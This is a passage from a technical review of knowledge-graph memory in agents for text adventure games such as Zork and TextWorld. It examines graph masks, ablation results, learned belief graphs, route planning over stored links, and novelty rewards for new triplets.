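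Ammanabrolu and Riedl credit the graph's persistent memory for the faster learning, because all three versions of KG-DQN, which share the graph, learned at about the same speed. But the versions also share other features, such as estimating the value of a whole command, while LSTM-DQN scores the verb and the object separately and averages the two. The researchers did not test KG-DQN without a graph, so their results can't separate the effect of memory from that of the rest of the design. *An Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents for Text-based Games* (2022) describes this as a general problem in the field, where handwritten rules and other differences between agents make it hard to compare their networks.

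The games may not have required much memory. Each agent was tested on the game it had trained on, so it could learn which command works after which text without keeping track of the house. LSTM-DQN, which has no record of earlier rooms, finished just as quickly.

The evidence for pruning is better because that comparison changes nothing else. With pre-training in both cases, pruning cut steps on the small games from 131.7 to 73.7, or by 44%.

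### The graph mask

KG-DQN needs a complete list of acceptable commands before play begins, which is practical for a small TextWorld game but not for Zork. *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces* (Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht, 2020) introduced KG-A2C, an agent that doesn't need this list. It chooses a template, such as "put ___ in ___", then fills the blanks one at a time, with each choice depending on the earlier ones. Here, it might choose "knife" and then "fridge".

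Before the agent fills a blank, the software rules out every word that is not in the graph. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht call this filter the graph mask and define it as

mₜ = {o : o ∈ Gₜ and o ∈ V},

where Gₜ is the graph at step t and V is the game's vocabulary. To get as many usable objects as possible into the graph, the software picks out nouns and adjectives from the text and tries the command "examine" on each. If the game accepts the word, the agent links it to the node "you" and, unless the player is carrying the object, to the current room.

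For the Zork kitchen scene, Ryu and colleagues list about 40 words in KG-A2C's mask. With 40 words per blank, the 237 templates allow at most about 380,000 commands. That is about 1/300 of the 115 million possible without the mask, but still far more than the 17 valid ones. Some of the 40 words, such as "of" and "with", can't name an object. Others, such as "rug" and "trophy", belong to the living room next door, which the agent had already visited. The mask covers the whole graph, so it grows as the agent explores, although a player can usually handle only what is nearby.

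KG-A2C learns from the game's rewards and from a second signal. During training, Jericho supplies the valid commands for the current state, and the network learns to give their templates a high probability. For the blanks, it learns to give a high probability to the words in the graph mask, whether or not they appear in a valid command. If an object is missing from the graph, the mask therefore keeps the agent from using its name, and the second signal trains the network to give that name a low probability.

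### Tests of the mask and the graph vector

KG-A2C matched or beat TDQN, an agent that uses the same templates without a graph, on 23 of 28 Jericho games. This is weak evidence of the graph's effect, because TDQN also learns by a different method and played only one copy of each game at a time, while KG-A2C played 32. To isolate the graph's effect, Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht removed parts of KG-A2C and trained each version on Zork I.

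| Version | Graph mask | Graph vector | Score on Zork I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete KG-A2C | yes | yes | about 34 |
| Without the mask | no | yes | about 34 |
| Without the graph vector | yes | no | about 34 |
| Without any graph | no | no | about 34 |
| Without training on valid commands | yes | yes | 0 |
| Writing commands word by word, without templates | yes | yes | 8 |

The version without any graph scored as well as the complete agent, though it took slightly longer to reach that score. All four versions stopped after collecting most of the easy rewards, before fighting the troll. Templates and training on valid commands made a much larger difference. Without training on valid commands, the agent never scored a point, even with its graph and mask.

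Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht then compared KG-A2C with and without the mask on all 28 games. They report that the mask helped on 10 games and hurt on 6, and conclude that it is broadly useful. In their table of scores, however, the agent did better with the mask on 9 games and worse on 7, with 12 ties. The table also lists 27 points on Zork I for the version without a mask, although that version scored about 34 in the earlier test. When each score is divided by the game's maximum, the mask raises the average by less than one percentage point, which does not establish that it helps in general.

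The mask's effect varies widely between games. It raised the agent's score from 141 to 207.9 on *Detective* and from 9.6 to 14.3 on *Library*, but lowered it from 29.2 to 1 on *Deephome* and from 16.8 to 5.8 on *Sorcerer*. A mask that leaves out necessary words would produce losses like the last two, but Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht did not investigate the cause. They tested the effect of the graph vector only on *Zork I*, so the evidence on whether KG-A2C benefits from reading its graph is limited to that game.

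### Objects missing from the mask

In the Zork kitchen scene, KG-A2C's graph, like Q\*BERT's, has no "sack", although the text describes one on the table. It also has no "painting", although the agent is carrying one. The agent therefore can't take or open the sack. It also can't mention the painting, even though players score points in Zork by putting treasures like this one in the trophy case. Both words are in the text that the agent is reading at that moment, so an error in building the graph keeps the agent from using these objects.

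KG-A2C has a safeguard similar to KG-DQN's second exploration rate. With a set probability, it adds random words from the game's vocabulary to the mask. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht intended this for objects that the agent has to mention before encountering them, but it also gives the agent a small chance to use a word that extraction missed. The chance is small because the agent also has to choose the right template and word while the word is available.

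A language model that proposes commands can leave out necessary ones too. In *Keep CALM and Explore*, Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) trained the language model GPT-2 on transcripts of people playing hundreds of other text games. Their system, CALM, proposes 30 commands at each step, and a reinforcement-learning agent chooses among them. In the kitchen scene, CALM proposed "take sack" and "put painting in sack" but missed 10 of the 17 valid commands.

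Averaged over 28 games, CALM reached 9.4% of the maximum score and KG-A2C 10.8%. DRRN, which has no graph and chooses from Jericho's list of valid commands at every step, reached 13.0%. KG-A2C used the list only in training, and CALM never used it. The ranking suggests that a correct list of commands helps an agent more than a graph that approximates one.

### Scoring without a graph

Ryu and colleagues tested whether an agent like KG-A2C needs a graph. Their agent, TAC, fills templates in the same way but has no graph, no mask and no memory of earlier steps. It reads only the game's last reply, the room description, the inventory and the current score. During training, it sometimes plays a random valid command instead of its own choice. On ten Jericho games, TAC averaged 33.1% of the maximum score, against 24.8% for KG-A2C. The best of several later graph agents averaged 28.3% on nine of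 the ten games. TAC scored 25.4 on *Deephome*, where all the graph agents scored 1, but only 7.7 on *Ludicorp*, where KG-A2C scored 17.8.

Without the random valid commands, TAC scored nothing on Zork I, just as KG-A2C scored nothing without its training on valid commands. Much of both agents' success therefore comes from information that only the game engine has.

Ryu and colleagues also restricted TAC to valid commands throughout training, which amounts to a perfect mask. When TAC later played without the mask, its scores rose on two of five games but fell on the other three, including Zork I. They suspect that an agent trained this way never learns what to do after a command that has no effect.

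TAC's results do not show that memory is useless, because even the best agents, at 33% of the maximum score, were still in the early parts of most games. In those parts, the current room often contains everything needed for the next point. A game that requires an object from a distant room would be a better test.

### Whether agents use the meaning of the text

An agent's score can improve without the agent using what the text or the graph means. *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* (Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht, 2021) tested this on DRRN by replacing every text and command with a fixed list of random numbers, a method called hashing. The same text always got the same numbers, but two texts that differed by a single word got unrelated ones. For example, the numbers for a kitchen with a closed fridge had no similarity to those for the same kitchen with the fridge open.

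On 12 games, the average score rose from 21% of the maximum to 25%. On *Pentari* it nearly doubled, from 26.5 points to 51.9, while on *Zork I* it fell from 39.4 to 35.5. The agent could score this well because it played the same game repeatedly and chose from a short list of valid commands, so it only had to memorize which command had earned points in which situation. The researchers therefore recommend testing agents on games they did not train on, and without the list.

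They also give an example of what memorizing can't do. They trained another version of DRRN to infer which command came between two successive texts, which forces the network to represent what the texts describe. When they reused its text-reading part from Zork I in Zork III, the agent scored about 1 point after 10,000 steps. Agents trained from scratch scored about 0.4 after 100,000 steps, and the hashed agent, which had no learned text-reading part to carry over, scored about 0.3.

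Yao and colleagues did not test a graph agent, but their result affects how to interpret the scores of KG-DQN and KG-A2C. If the kitchen's description is the same before and after the agent has seen the potato in the pantry, a graph would still give the network a different input in each case. That could raise the score even if the network learned only that the two situations differ from the graph.

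*Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* tests this possibility. Its agent is DRRN with an added record of the names of adjacent rooms and the latest description of every room it has visited. The agent hashes this record, so the network can tell whether two records differ but not what they contain. On six games, the addition raised the average score from 28% of the maximum to 36%. KG-A2C reached 27%, although the researchers had chosen games on which it or another agent with a memory did well. Using a hash of the true game state instead, taken from the game engine, raised the average only to 37%.

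The unreadable memory helped, but the agent still needed to read the current text. When the researchers removed the networks that read it and left only the hashes, the average fell to 21%, and the score on Zork I dropped from 51.2 points to 4.1. They explain that the 2021 agent did well without reading because it hashed the game's reply, the inventory and the room description separately, so two situations with the same inventory still shared part of their input. With a single hash of the whole record, different situations share no input, and the agent has to learn each one from scratch.

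The comparison with KG-A2C is again uneven, because this agent chooses from the valid commands and finds the adjacent rooms by trying every direction and then restoring the game. A higher score with a graph also does not show that the agent uses the information in the triplets. Changing a single triplet and checking whether the agent's choice changes would be a more direct test.

### Limiting commands without a graph

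Recent work on Jericho limits the commands in other ways. *PriorZero* (2026) reports an action space of 55 for Zork I, presumably because its agent also chooses from valid commands. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a language model the list of valid commands and tells it to choose only from that list.

One experiment in *Discrete Flow Matching for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates its own commands instead of using Jericho's ready-made list. It fills the templates with at most 24 words from the latest reply, the room description and the inventory, then tests the resulting commands in the game engine. This set of words is smaller than KG-A2C's mask in the Zork kitchen, and it would include both the sack and the painting. The current text is usually a better source than a graph for finding possible commands, because the objects a player can handle are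 in the room or the inventory.

Memory matters more for deciding which possible commands are worthwhile. In the example house, "go south" is valid in the kitchen whether or not the agent has visited the pantry, but only an agent that remembers the potato has a reason to go back for it.

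## Learned graphs and the value of a correct graph

An agent can also learn to build its graph from the game's text alone, without extraction rules, correct graphs to train on or a pretrained language model. Adhikari and colleagues tried this with GATA (graph aided transformer agent), a reinforcement-learning agent for TextWorld's cooking games. They also gave some agents the correct graph from the game engine, to see how much a better memory could improve play.

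### A belief graph made of numbers

GATA's belief graph is a table with one cell for each combination of 10 relations, 99 possible subjects and 99 possible objects, or 98,010 cells. Each cell contains a number between −1 and 1 for the strength of that relation, so the number for "knife, on, table" should change when the agent takes the knife. The researchers named the relations, subjects and objects, but the network had to learn when each relation holds.

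After each command, a part of GATA called the graph updater computes a new table in three steps:

Δgₜ = f_Δ(h_G, h_O, h_A)

hₜ = RNN(Δgₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Gₜ = f_d(hₜ)

- h_G, h_O and h_A are numerical encodings of the previous table Gₜ₋₁, the new text Oₜ and the last command Aₜ₋₁.
- f_Δ is a network that combines the three into Δgₜ, a summary of what has changed.
- RNN is a recurrent neural network, which carries a vector h from step to step. It merges the change with the old memory hₜ₋₁ to produce the new memory hₜ.
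- f_d is a small network that turns hₜ into the full table.

With a command generator like the one Zelinka and colleagues built, a triplet stays in the graph until a command deletes it. GATA recomputes every number in its graph at every step, so it needs no delete commands, and later text can correct an earlier mistake. But a correct fact can fade even when nothing in the game has changed.

### Training without true graphs

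Adhikari and colleagues trained the graph updater before the agent played for points, using logged moves from a separate set of cooking games. They tried two training tasks, neither of which requires a correct graph.

In observation generation, a second network receives only the belief graph and the last command and has to rebuild the game's text word by word. The loss, which training reduces, is

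L = −Σᵢ log p(Oₜⁱ | Oₜ¹, …, Oₜⁱ⁻¹, Gₜ, Aₜ₋₁),

where Oₜⁱ is the i-th word of the text. The loss is low if the network gives each correct word a high probability, which it can do only if the graph contains the necessary information.

In contrastive observation classification, a network D receives the belief graph and a text, and estimates the probability that the text is the one the game printed at that step. Half of the texts are real, and half are random texts Õ from elsewhere in the data. Over a game of K steps, the loss is

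L = −(1/K) Σₜ [log D(Oₜ, Gₜ) + log(1 − D(Õₜ, Gₜ))].

On new games, the classifier was right 97% of the time. Its task is easier than rebuilding the text, since a random text often describes a different room. The rebuilt texts reached a word F1 of 0.68. In one example, the real kitchen has a cookbook on the table and a knife on the counter, but the rebuilt description swaps them. It also leaves out a potato, an onion and two of the three foods in the fridge. The mistakes could come from the belief graph or from the network that writes the text.

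Both tasks have a weakness as memory training. The updater reads the text Oₜ just before the graph is used to reproduce or recognize it, so the loss never directly rewards keeping a fact about a room the agent has left.

After this training, Adhikari and colleagues froze the updater and trained an action selector on the game's rewards. The selector reads the belief graph, usually with the latest text, and scores every command on a list supplied by the game.

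### Results on unseen games

The games have four levels of difficulty. In level 1, there is one room and the agent has to cut one ingredient. In level 2, it also has to cook the ingredient. Level 3 has nine rooms and one ingredient, which the agent only has to find. Level 4 has six rooms and up to three ingredients to cut and cook. A fifth set mixes the four levels. The agents trained on 20 or 100 games from a set and then played new games, 20 for each of the four levels.

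The researchers compared GATA with Tr-DQN, a similar agent that reads only the latest text, and with two variants of their own. One variant builds a discrete graph with a command generator trained on true graphs. The other receives the true full graph at every step. The table shows the best version of each agent. The gains are relative improvements over Tr-DQN, averaged over the ten settings (five sets of games at two training sizes), and the scores are plain averages from the same results.

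| Agent | Average score (% of maximum) | Average gain over Tr-DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Tr-DQN, text only | 34.0 | – |
| Discrete graph | 30.3 | −1.2% |
| Discrete graph and text | 36.6 | +14.9% |
| GATA's continuous graph | 39.2 | +20.2% |
| GATA's continuous graph and text | 39.0 | +24.2% |
| True full graph | 55.9 | +81.6% |
| True full graph and text | 48.6 | +54.6% |

GATA's average gain of 24.2% depends heavily on one of the ten settings. On level 3 with 20 training games, Tr-DQN scored 16.7% and GATA 41.7%, an improvement of 150%. Without this setting, the average gain is 10.3%. The test scores are also noisy. The two level 3 scores correspond to 10 and 25 points out of 60, and the other single-level scores are also whole numbers of points, so each probably comes from a single training run.

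The 24.2% gain is also the best among eight versions of GATA. All eight beat Tr-DQN, with gains as low as 4.8% and an average of 14%. Tr-DRQN, a text agent with a recurrent memory but no graph, gained only 3.9%.

GATA's advantage over Tr-DQN is much larger on new games than on the games it trained on. The version that beat Tr-DQN by 24.2% on new games was only 0.6% ahead on its training games. Without the text, the best version scored about 9% lower than Tr-DQN on its training games but 20% higher on new games. The graph seems to help the agent learn something that carries over to other houses and recipes.

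### Errors or unseen facts

Unlike a belief graph, the full graph has no errors and includes facts that the agent has not yet come across. The difference between 24.2% and 81.6% therefore does not measure only the effect of GATA's mistakes. Separating the two effects would require an agent that plays with the true seen graph.

Adhikari and colleagues included this comparison in an earlier version of their paper, also released in 2020. In that version, a command generator builds a discrete belief graph. The table shows scores on new games after training on 100 games, and the average gain over both training sizes.

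| What the agent reads | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average gain over Tr-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (Tr-DQN) | 62.5 | 32.0 | 38.3 | 17.7 | – |
| Belief graph | 62.5 | 30.0 | 45.0 | 26.4 | +17.2% |
| Belief graph and text | 62.5 | 32.0 | 48.3 | 20.0 | +21.6% |
| True seen graph | 58.8 | 33.0 | 43.3 | 30.9 | +23.9% |
| True full graph | 95.0 | 95.0 | 70.0 | 37.3 | +95.0% |

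Replacing the belief graph with the true seen graph raised the gain by 7 percentage points, which could be chance given the noise in the scores. Adding the unseen facts raised it by another 71 points, so about nine tenths of the gap comes from what the agent has not seen. The full-graph agent had an extra advantage because the part of its network that reads the graph had its own pre-training, but a version without this pre-training still gained 86% in the same settings.

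Errors matter even less with GATA's continuous graph. On levels 1 to 4, its best versions gained 26% without the game's text and 31% with it, at least as much as the agent given the true graph of what it had seen.

The full graph helps most on levels 1 and 2, where there is only one room and the only facts to discover are the recipe in the cookbook and the contents of closed containers. The agent has to read the cookbook to know how to cut and cook the ingredient, but it earns no point for reading it, and a mistake in preparation ends the game. Even a perfect memory would not help an agent that never opens the cookbook, whereas an agent with the full graph presumably has the recipe from the start. This would explain most of the difference between 33% and 95% on level 2.

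Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Text-based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Commonsense Knowledge*, found the same pattern on 20 of the one-room games, where an agent with the full graph clearly beat one whose graph grew with its observations. The growing graph may have contained errors, but an agent in a single room has few earlier observations to forget.

Memory matters more on level 4, where the agent has to combine a recipe with ingredients from several rooms. The true seen graph raised the score there from 17.7% to 30.9%, and the full graph added only 6.4 points more.

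Even an agent given the true graph must still work out what to do next. In *Perceiving the World*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2022) used the true-graph version of GATA as their baseline on games with three ingredients. It scored 57% on games with six rooms and 48% on games with eight. Their own agent, which also takes a graph as input, answers yes-or-no questions about which subtasks are available, such as getting the apple, then removes irrelevant commands. It scored 71% on the six-room games and 53% on the eight-room games. Given perfect answers to these questions, it solved all the six-room games and scored nearly 80% on the eight-room games.

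### Errors during training

The two versions of Adhikari and colleagues' paper also suggest that graph errors do more harm during training than during testing. In the earlier version, the action selector trained on true graphs and used its own belief graph only in testing. In the final version, it used the discrete belief graph in training too. With 100 training games and no text input, the earlier agent scored 15.1% above Tr-DQN on levels 1 to 4, while the final agent scored 22.6% below Tr-DQN.

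A network trained on a faulty graph can in principle learn to adjust to the errors, but here the errors seem to have made learning harder. The same situation can appear with different errors each time, so the agent may see no consistent link between a fact in the graph and the reward. The two versions may differ in other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive.

### Readable or continuous

A person can read and correct a discrete graph, which is a list of triplets, but its updater must either store or drop each fact. If the text doesn't make clear whether the knife is on the table or the counter, a continuous graph can hold an intermediate value for both until the agent learns more. Yu attributes the lower scores of agents with discrete graphs partly to this rounding, along with accumulated errors and the lack of a record of when each fact entered the graph.

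Adhikari and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Adding the text raised the best discrete version's average score from 30.3% to 36.6%, and they argue that the text helps the agent recover from errors in its graph. The continuous graph did just as well without the text. On the mixed set of games, all eight discrete versions scored below Tr-DQN, while six of the eight continuous versions beat it after training on 100 games. They suggest that relations such as "west of", which one-room games never use, may confuse an agent with a discrete graph.

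None of this directly measures recovery from errors. The two kinds of agent also differ in more than the form of their graphs. GATA's updater has a recurrent memory and learned from text, while the discrete updater has only its triplets and learned from true graphs. The recurrent memory could account for part of GATA's advantage.

The continuous graph is hard to interpret. The network uses the cell labeled "knife, on, table" to store information, but training doesn't force that cell to represent whether the knife is on the table. Adhikari and colleagues describe the graph as a recurrent hidden state with loosely attached labels. To make any pattern visible when they plotted the graph, they had to subtract its average over all games.

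To test what the table contains, they also trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts which relations hold between two things from the pair's ten numbers and encodings of their names. On new games, the probe reached an F1 of 0.79 with the graph trained on observation generation and 0.75 with the one trained on classification, compared with 0.97 with the true seen graph and 0.72 with the hidden state of a text agent that had the same training but no graph. GATA's table therefore holds much of the seen graph, but only slightly more than an ordinary recurrent memory does.

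The probe is not accurate enough to turn the table into a usable list of triplets. It was exactly right on 70% of related pairs and 86% of unrelated ones. A table of 99 things has 9,702 ordered pairs, nearly all of them unrelated. Even if the probe were wrong on only 1% of the unrelated pairs, the list would contain almost 100 false triplets, about twice as many as the true ones in an average cooking game.

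This makes the repairs for stale facts hard to apply to GATA. A program can't find and delete the number that represents the knife's old location, or mark a plan that depends on that location as outdated. It could only supply new text and rely on the network to adjust.

### After language-model agents

Yu's TDGU (2023) was meant to make discrete graphs accurate enough to compete. Its final graphs were more accurate than those of the older command generator, but Yu did not test whether an agent plays better with them. Yu proposed adding pretrained language models as future work.

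Language-model agents such as AriGraph instead returned to plain triplets, which, unlike GATA's table of 98,010 numbers, can go straight into a prompt. They also work without the list of names that GATA needed in advance. Adhikari and colleagues had hoped to drop this list so that an agent could move from cooking games to games written for people, though they expected this to make the graph even harder to interpret. GATA has since served mainly as a baseline, including for AriGraph.

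In 2026, Gao, Dong and colleagues also trained a memory by predicting text, but in a readable form. Their language models write lists of facts, and learned to do so by predicting the game's next text instead of rebuilding the current one. This tests memory better because, if the agent is about to walk back into the kitchen, the list has to contain what the agent saw there earlier.

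## Planning and exploring with an incomplete graph

Suppose the agent in the example house is in the kitchen and needs the red apple, but its belief graph does not contain the triplet "red apple, in, fridge". The triplet may be absent because it is false, because the agent has never looked in the fridge, or because the extraction step missed it. The best next command is different in each case.

| Why the triplet is absent | What happened | Sensible next command |
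|---|---|---|
| The fact is false | The agent opened the fridge and found only milk. | "go south", to search the pantry |
| Nobody has looked | The fridge is still closed. | "open fridge" |
| Extraction failed | The agent opened the fridge and the game printed "a red apple", but the extraction step skipped it. | "look", to read the text again |

An agent that treats triplets missing from its graph as false (database designers call this the closed-world assumption) walks past a closed fridge without opening it. An agent that treats them all as unknown may keep opening the same fridge, as ChatGPT did with Zork's mailbox in Gerrits's study.

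An agent looking for an apple can remove part of the ambiguity in an incomplete graph by storing its own searches, for example as "fridge, searched at, step 8". If the fridge has such a triplet, the apple is probably elsewhere, and if not, the agent should open it. But if the agent searched the fridge and failed to extract the apple from the text, it would wrongly rule out the fridge, and only rereading the text could correct the mistake.

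### Routes over stored links

Rooms and the links between them are the part of the graph that software can use most directly. A simple search finds the shortest route between two known rooms:

1. Start with the agent's current room.
2. Find every new room one link away, and note the command that leads there.
3. Repeat from those rooms until the search reaches the destination.
4. Trace the noted commands back to get the route.

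The search finds a route from the pantry to the bedroom using the links "pantry, south of, kitchen" and "kitchen, east of, bedroom", and returns "go north, go west". The agent has only walked these passages in the opposite direction, so the route depends on both being two-way.

Anokhin and colleagues give their agent such a search as a command alongside the game's own. When the language model chooses "go to bedroom", for example, the software works out the best route from the stored links. The prompt recommends this command for any destination more than one step away. It works only for rooms already in the graph, so the agent needs another method to find new ones.

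### Listing unexplored exits

Before the agent plans, a separate call to the language model checks whether any sub-goal in the current plan requires finding something. If so, the software lists the exits that the agent has noticed but not used, and adds them to the prompt. For each room, it works as follows:

1. Collect the triplets that start at the room and represent an exit, such as "kitchen, has exit, south".
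2. Collect the triplets that end at the room and represent a link to a known room, such as "pantry, south of, kitchen".
3. For each link, remove the matching exit.

Before the agent has visited the pantry, the list for the kitchen contains the south exit. Afterward it is empty.

The published pseudocode seems to leave the exit the agent just came through on the list. Suppose the agent walks south from the kitchen to the pantry, whose description mentions an exit to the north. The graph then contains "pantry, has exit, north" and "pantry, south of, kitchen". Step 2 does not find the second link, because it starts at the pantry instead of ending there, so the north exit stays on the list. To avoid this, the graph would also need the reverse link, "kitchen, north of, pantry".

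The software recognizes exits using hand-written knowledge, which is easy to supply for a house where every exit is a compass direction. In Zork, however, the player enters the white house through a window, and other routes lead through a trap door and up a chimney. In *MANGO*, a set of map questions about 53 text games, Ding, Fang and colleagues (2024) mention that typing "pray" at Zork's altar moves the player to a forest, an exit that someone writing rules in advance would be very unlikely to anticipate.

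The list also leaves out closed containers. An agent looking for the apple would see the south exit on its list but not the fridge beside it. The same method could list them by collecting every object with the triplet "is, closed" that the agent has not yet opened.

### How one wrong link misleads the agent

A stale location can lead an agent to store "pantry, south of, bedroom" instead of "pantry, south of, kitchen". If the agent is in the bedroom and chooses "go to pantry", the search returns "go south". The game replies that there is no way south, but this reply yields no new triplet and the graph still lacks the correct link to the kitchen, so the next search returns the same route.

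False links do harm out of proportion to their number. A false link between two distant rooms looks like a shortcut, so a search for the shortest route will use it instead of the longer, correct route. A missing link causes a detour, or at worst leaves the agent unable to plan a route to a room it already knew.

Longer routes are also more likely to contain an error. The average route in the first 70 steps of Ding and colleagues' Zork I solution has about seven links. If each link had a hypothetical 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a seven-link route would have a 0.95⁷, or about 70%, chance of being correct.

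If the agent carries out the whole route without checking its position, the commands after a failed move start from the wrong room and may lead anywhere. If it then stores links based on where it expected to be, it adds more false links to the graph. It is safer to compare the room's printed name with the expected one after every move. If they differ, the agent can delete the link it just used and search again.

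This check depends on room names being unique, and they often aren't. In the game *Night*, hallways on different floors are all named "Hall". A graph that identifies rooms by name would merge them into one node with all their exits, so a route could enter the hall on one floor and leave it on another. To build correct maps, Ding and colleagues looked up each room's hidden identification number in the game's code and gave the halls distinct names, such as one for the north end of the first floor. An agent playing the game can't see these numbers and would have to tell the rooms apart by how it reached them.

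### Passages that do not reverse

In half of the runs, Gerrits gave the chatbots a prompt based on Zork's manual, which warns that going south does not always lead back after going north. Some passages bend, so the way back is in a different direction, and others only work one way.

The trap door in the living room is one-way until the player finds a way to keep it open. In one run, Claude went through it and saw it slam shut. It got out through a chimney, which it could climb only after dropping most of its possessions, including a painting. Back in the living room, Claude opened the trap door and went down to fetch its treasures, and the door closed and locked behind it again.

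A graph with the triplet "cellar, below, living room" would have encouraged the same mistake. The triplet correctly describes where the rooms are, but a search that treats it as a passage would include "go up" as a way back. The triplet "living room, go down, cellar" avoids this because it records only the move the agent made. Still, plain triplets can't easily express that the chimney is open only to a player with a light load.

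The most cautious method is to store a reverse link only after testing it. Ding and colleagues did this for their maps by trying the opposite direction in the game and discarding every reverse link that did not lead back. For an agent, each test usually takes two extra commands, and at a trap door the test can leave the agent locked in. A compromise that takes fewer commands is to store the reverse link as a guess and prefer confirmed links when planning.

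The rooms in Zork's maze share the same description, so an agent can't identify them by name, and reversing a move may not return it to the previous room. Claude dropped objects there to mark its path and tell the rooms apart, a reasonable strategy that human players also use. Gerrits considers this redundant because Claude could retrace its steps from the conversation, but retracing works only if the passages reverse. In one run, Claude chose the wrong object to drop, its lantern, and later entered a dark area without a light.

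### Tests of map-building by language models

Ding and colleagues tested how well language models can build a map from a transcript. The model reads up to the first 70 steps of a game's solution and answers two kinds of question. A destination question gives a starting room and a list of moves, and asks where they lead. A route question asks how to get from one room to another. A question is hard if it involves a move that isn't in the transcript, such as going back north through a passage that the player took south.

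The table shows the results for the two best models, on the questions that both answered in a readable format.

| Model | Destination, easy | Destination, hard | Route, easy | Route, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57% | 32% | 15% | 3% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 59% | 58% | 48% |

The destination scores are slightly inflated because they give partial credit for names that share letters with the correct one. A route counts as correct only if it leads to the destination when software follows it on the map. On a sample of 61 questions, the student authors scored 100% on destinations and 82% on routes. They all had to take notes, such as drawing a map, and needed about half an hour per route question.

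The models sometimes invented rooms or links, and after one such mistake the rest of the answer usually went wrong. GPT-4 also did worse on larger maps and longer routes. Ding and colleagues report that confusing room names also lowered its scores. But their measure of confusion, as printed, adds up how much each room's name differs from the name least similar to it, so it grows with the number of rooms and may only reflect the size of the map.

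Ding and colleagues also tried AriGraph's approach, in which a language model turns the text into links and a program searches them. GPT-3.5 got 70.5% of the links right when it received them one at a time with five examples. Its accuracy fell to 6.3% when it had to convert a whole transcript at once, because one error made all the later steps wrong. They concluded that the approach was not promising.

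That conclusion was premature, since they tested only GPT-3.5, the weaker of their two GPT models, on six games. An agent that stores links as it plays also avoids the harder task, because it handles one step at a time and each observation shows where it has arrived. The TextCraft results suggest that more recent models are much better at reading single observations. Combining many observations seems harder, and GPT-5.1 still did poorly on directions in Liu and colleagues' test, partly because the agents left doors untried.

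A correct map helps a model choose its moves. Ding and colleagues took 284 points in the games where the best command was a movement and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the next command. Both models did significantly better when the prompt included the true directions to nearby rooms, even though the transcript contained enough information to work them out.

### A reward for new triplets

A reinforcement-learning agent can also use its graph to learn to explore. Ammanabrolu and colleagues tried this in 2020 with MC!Q\*BERT, an extension of Q\*BERT. It addresses the common problem that many necessary actions in text games earn no points. In Zork, for example, a monster called a grue eats players who walk through the dark cellar without a light, but picking up the lamp earns no points.

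MC!Q\*BERT therefore earns an additional reward for learning something new:

r_IM,ₜ = Δ(KG_global − KGₜ), with KG_global = KG₁ ∪ … ∪ KGₜ₋₁

- KGₜ is the agent's graph at step t.
- KG_global is the set of all triplets that have ever been in its graph, including in earlier games.
- The minus sign stands for the difference between two sets.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues explain that the agent earns the reward when it adds triplets it has never had before. The difference therefore counts new triplets in effect, although read literally it contains old triplets that the current graph lacks. For example, the agent earns a reward for entering the kitchen the first time but not for entering it again in a later game.

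The total reward is

rₜ = r_g,ₜ + α · r_IM,ₜ · (r_g,ₜ + ε) / r_max,

where r_g,ₜ is the game's own reward, r_max is the maximum score of the game, α sets the weight of the graph reward, and ε is a small number that keeps the graph reward above zero when the agent scores no points. Suppose α and ε are both 1, and the agent adds six new triplets in Zork I, where the maximum is 350. If the step earns no points, the total reward is 6 · 1/350, or 0.017. If it earns 10 points, the total is 10 + 6 · 11/350, or 10.19. The graph reward therefore stays small enough not to distract the agent from the game's score.

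### Bottlenecks and backtracking

MC!Q\*BERT also uses the new triplets to detect when it is stuck. Ammanabrolu and colleagues define a bottleneck as a state that every player must pass through to earn further points. For example, all paths into Zork's kitchen lead through the area behind the house. The agent assumes it has reached a bottleneck when neither its score nor its graph reward has improved for a set number of steps. Using the score alone would cause false alarms, because an agent exploring new rooms may not score for a long time.

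The agent then backtracks:

1. It takes the sequence of states that led to its best result so far.
2. Starting from the last state and moving backward, it returns to each one and trains a new policy (a rule for choosing actions) from there for a fixed number of steps.
3. If a new policy beats the best result, the agent freezes it, adds it to a chain of policies and continues from there.
4. If no starting point leads to an improvement, training ends.

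MC!Q\*BERT requires a game that responds the same way every time, so that its frozen policies lead back to the same states. Ordinary Q\*BERT doesn't need this, which gives MC!Q\*BERT an advantage in any comparison between the two.

Both versions of MC!Q\*BERT in the table use backtracking, and only one also uses the graph reward. The scores are maximum scores averaged over five training runs. Word F1 measures the accuracy of the question answering that builds the graph.

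| Game | Word F1 (%) | Without graph reward | With graph reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 63.2 | 320 | 330 |
| Pentari | 68.4 | 56 | 58 |
| Ludicorp | 60.0 | 19 | 22.8 |
| Balances | 56.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Temple | 49.2 | 8 | 8 |
| Library | 46.5 | 19 | 19 |
| Zork I | 44.6 | 32 | 41.6 |
| Ztuu | 29.8 | 5 | 11.8 |
| Deephome | 9.3 | 8 | 6 |

The graph reward raised the score on five games, lowered it on one and made no difference on three. On Zork I, the agent without it went straight to the kitchen and the cellar, which earn 10 and 25 points. It forgot how to get a jeweled egg worth 5 points and never got past the grue. The agent with the graph reward collected the egg, learned to take the lamp and got through the cellar to a painting. It scored 41.6 points, only 12% of the maximum.

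### When false triplets earn the reward

The reward formula does not distinguish true triplets from false ones. When Q\*BERT wrongly stores that a path or a tree is "animate", the agent receives the same reward as for discovering a lamp. If extraction misses the lamp, the agent receives nothing for finding it. False triplets can also hide a bottleneck, because each new one looks like progress.

Two things limit the reward an agent can get from false facts. Each triplet earns the reward only once, so the agent cannot collect more by removing a false fact and adding it again. The question-answering model also gives the same answers when it receives the same text. But its input includes the inventory and the game's last reply, so its answers about one room can vary between visits, and each new false triplet earns another reward.

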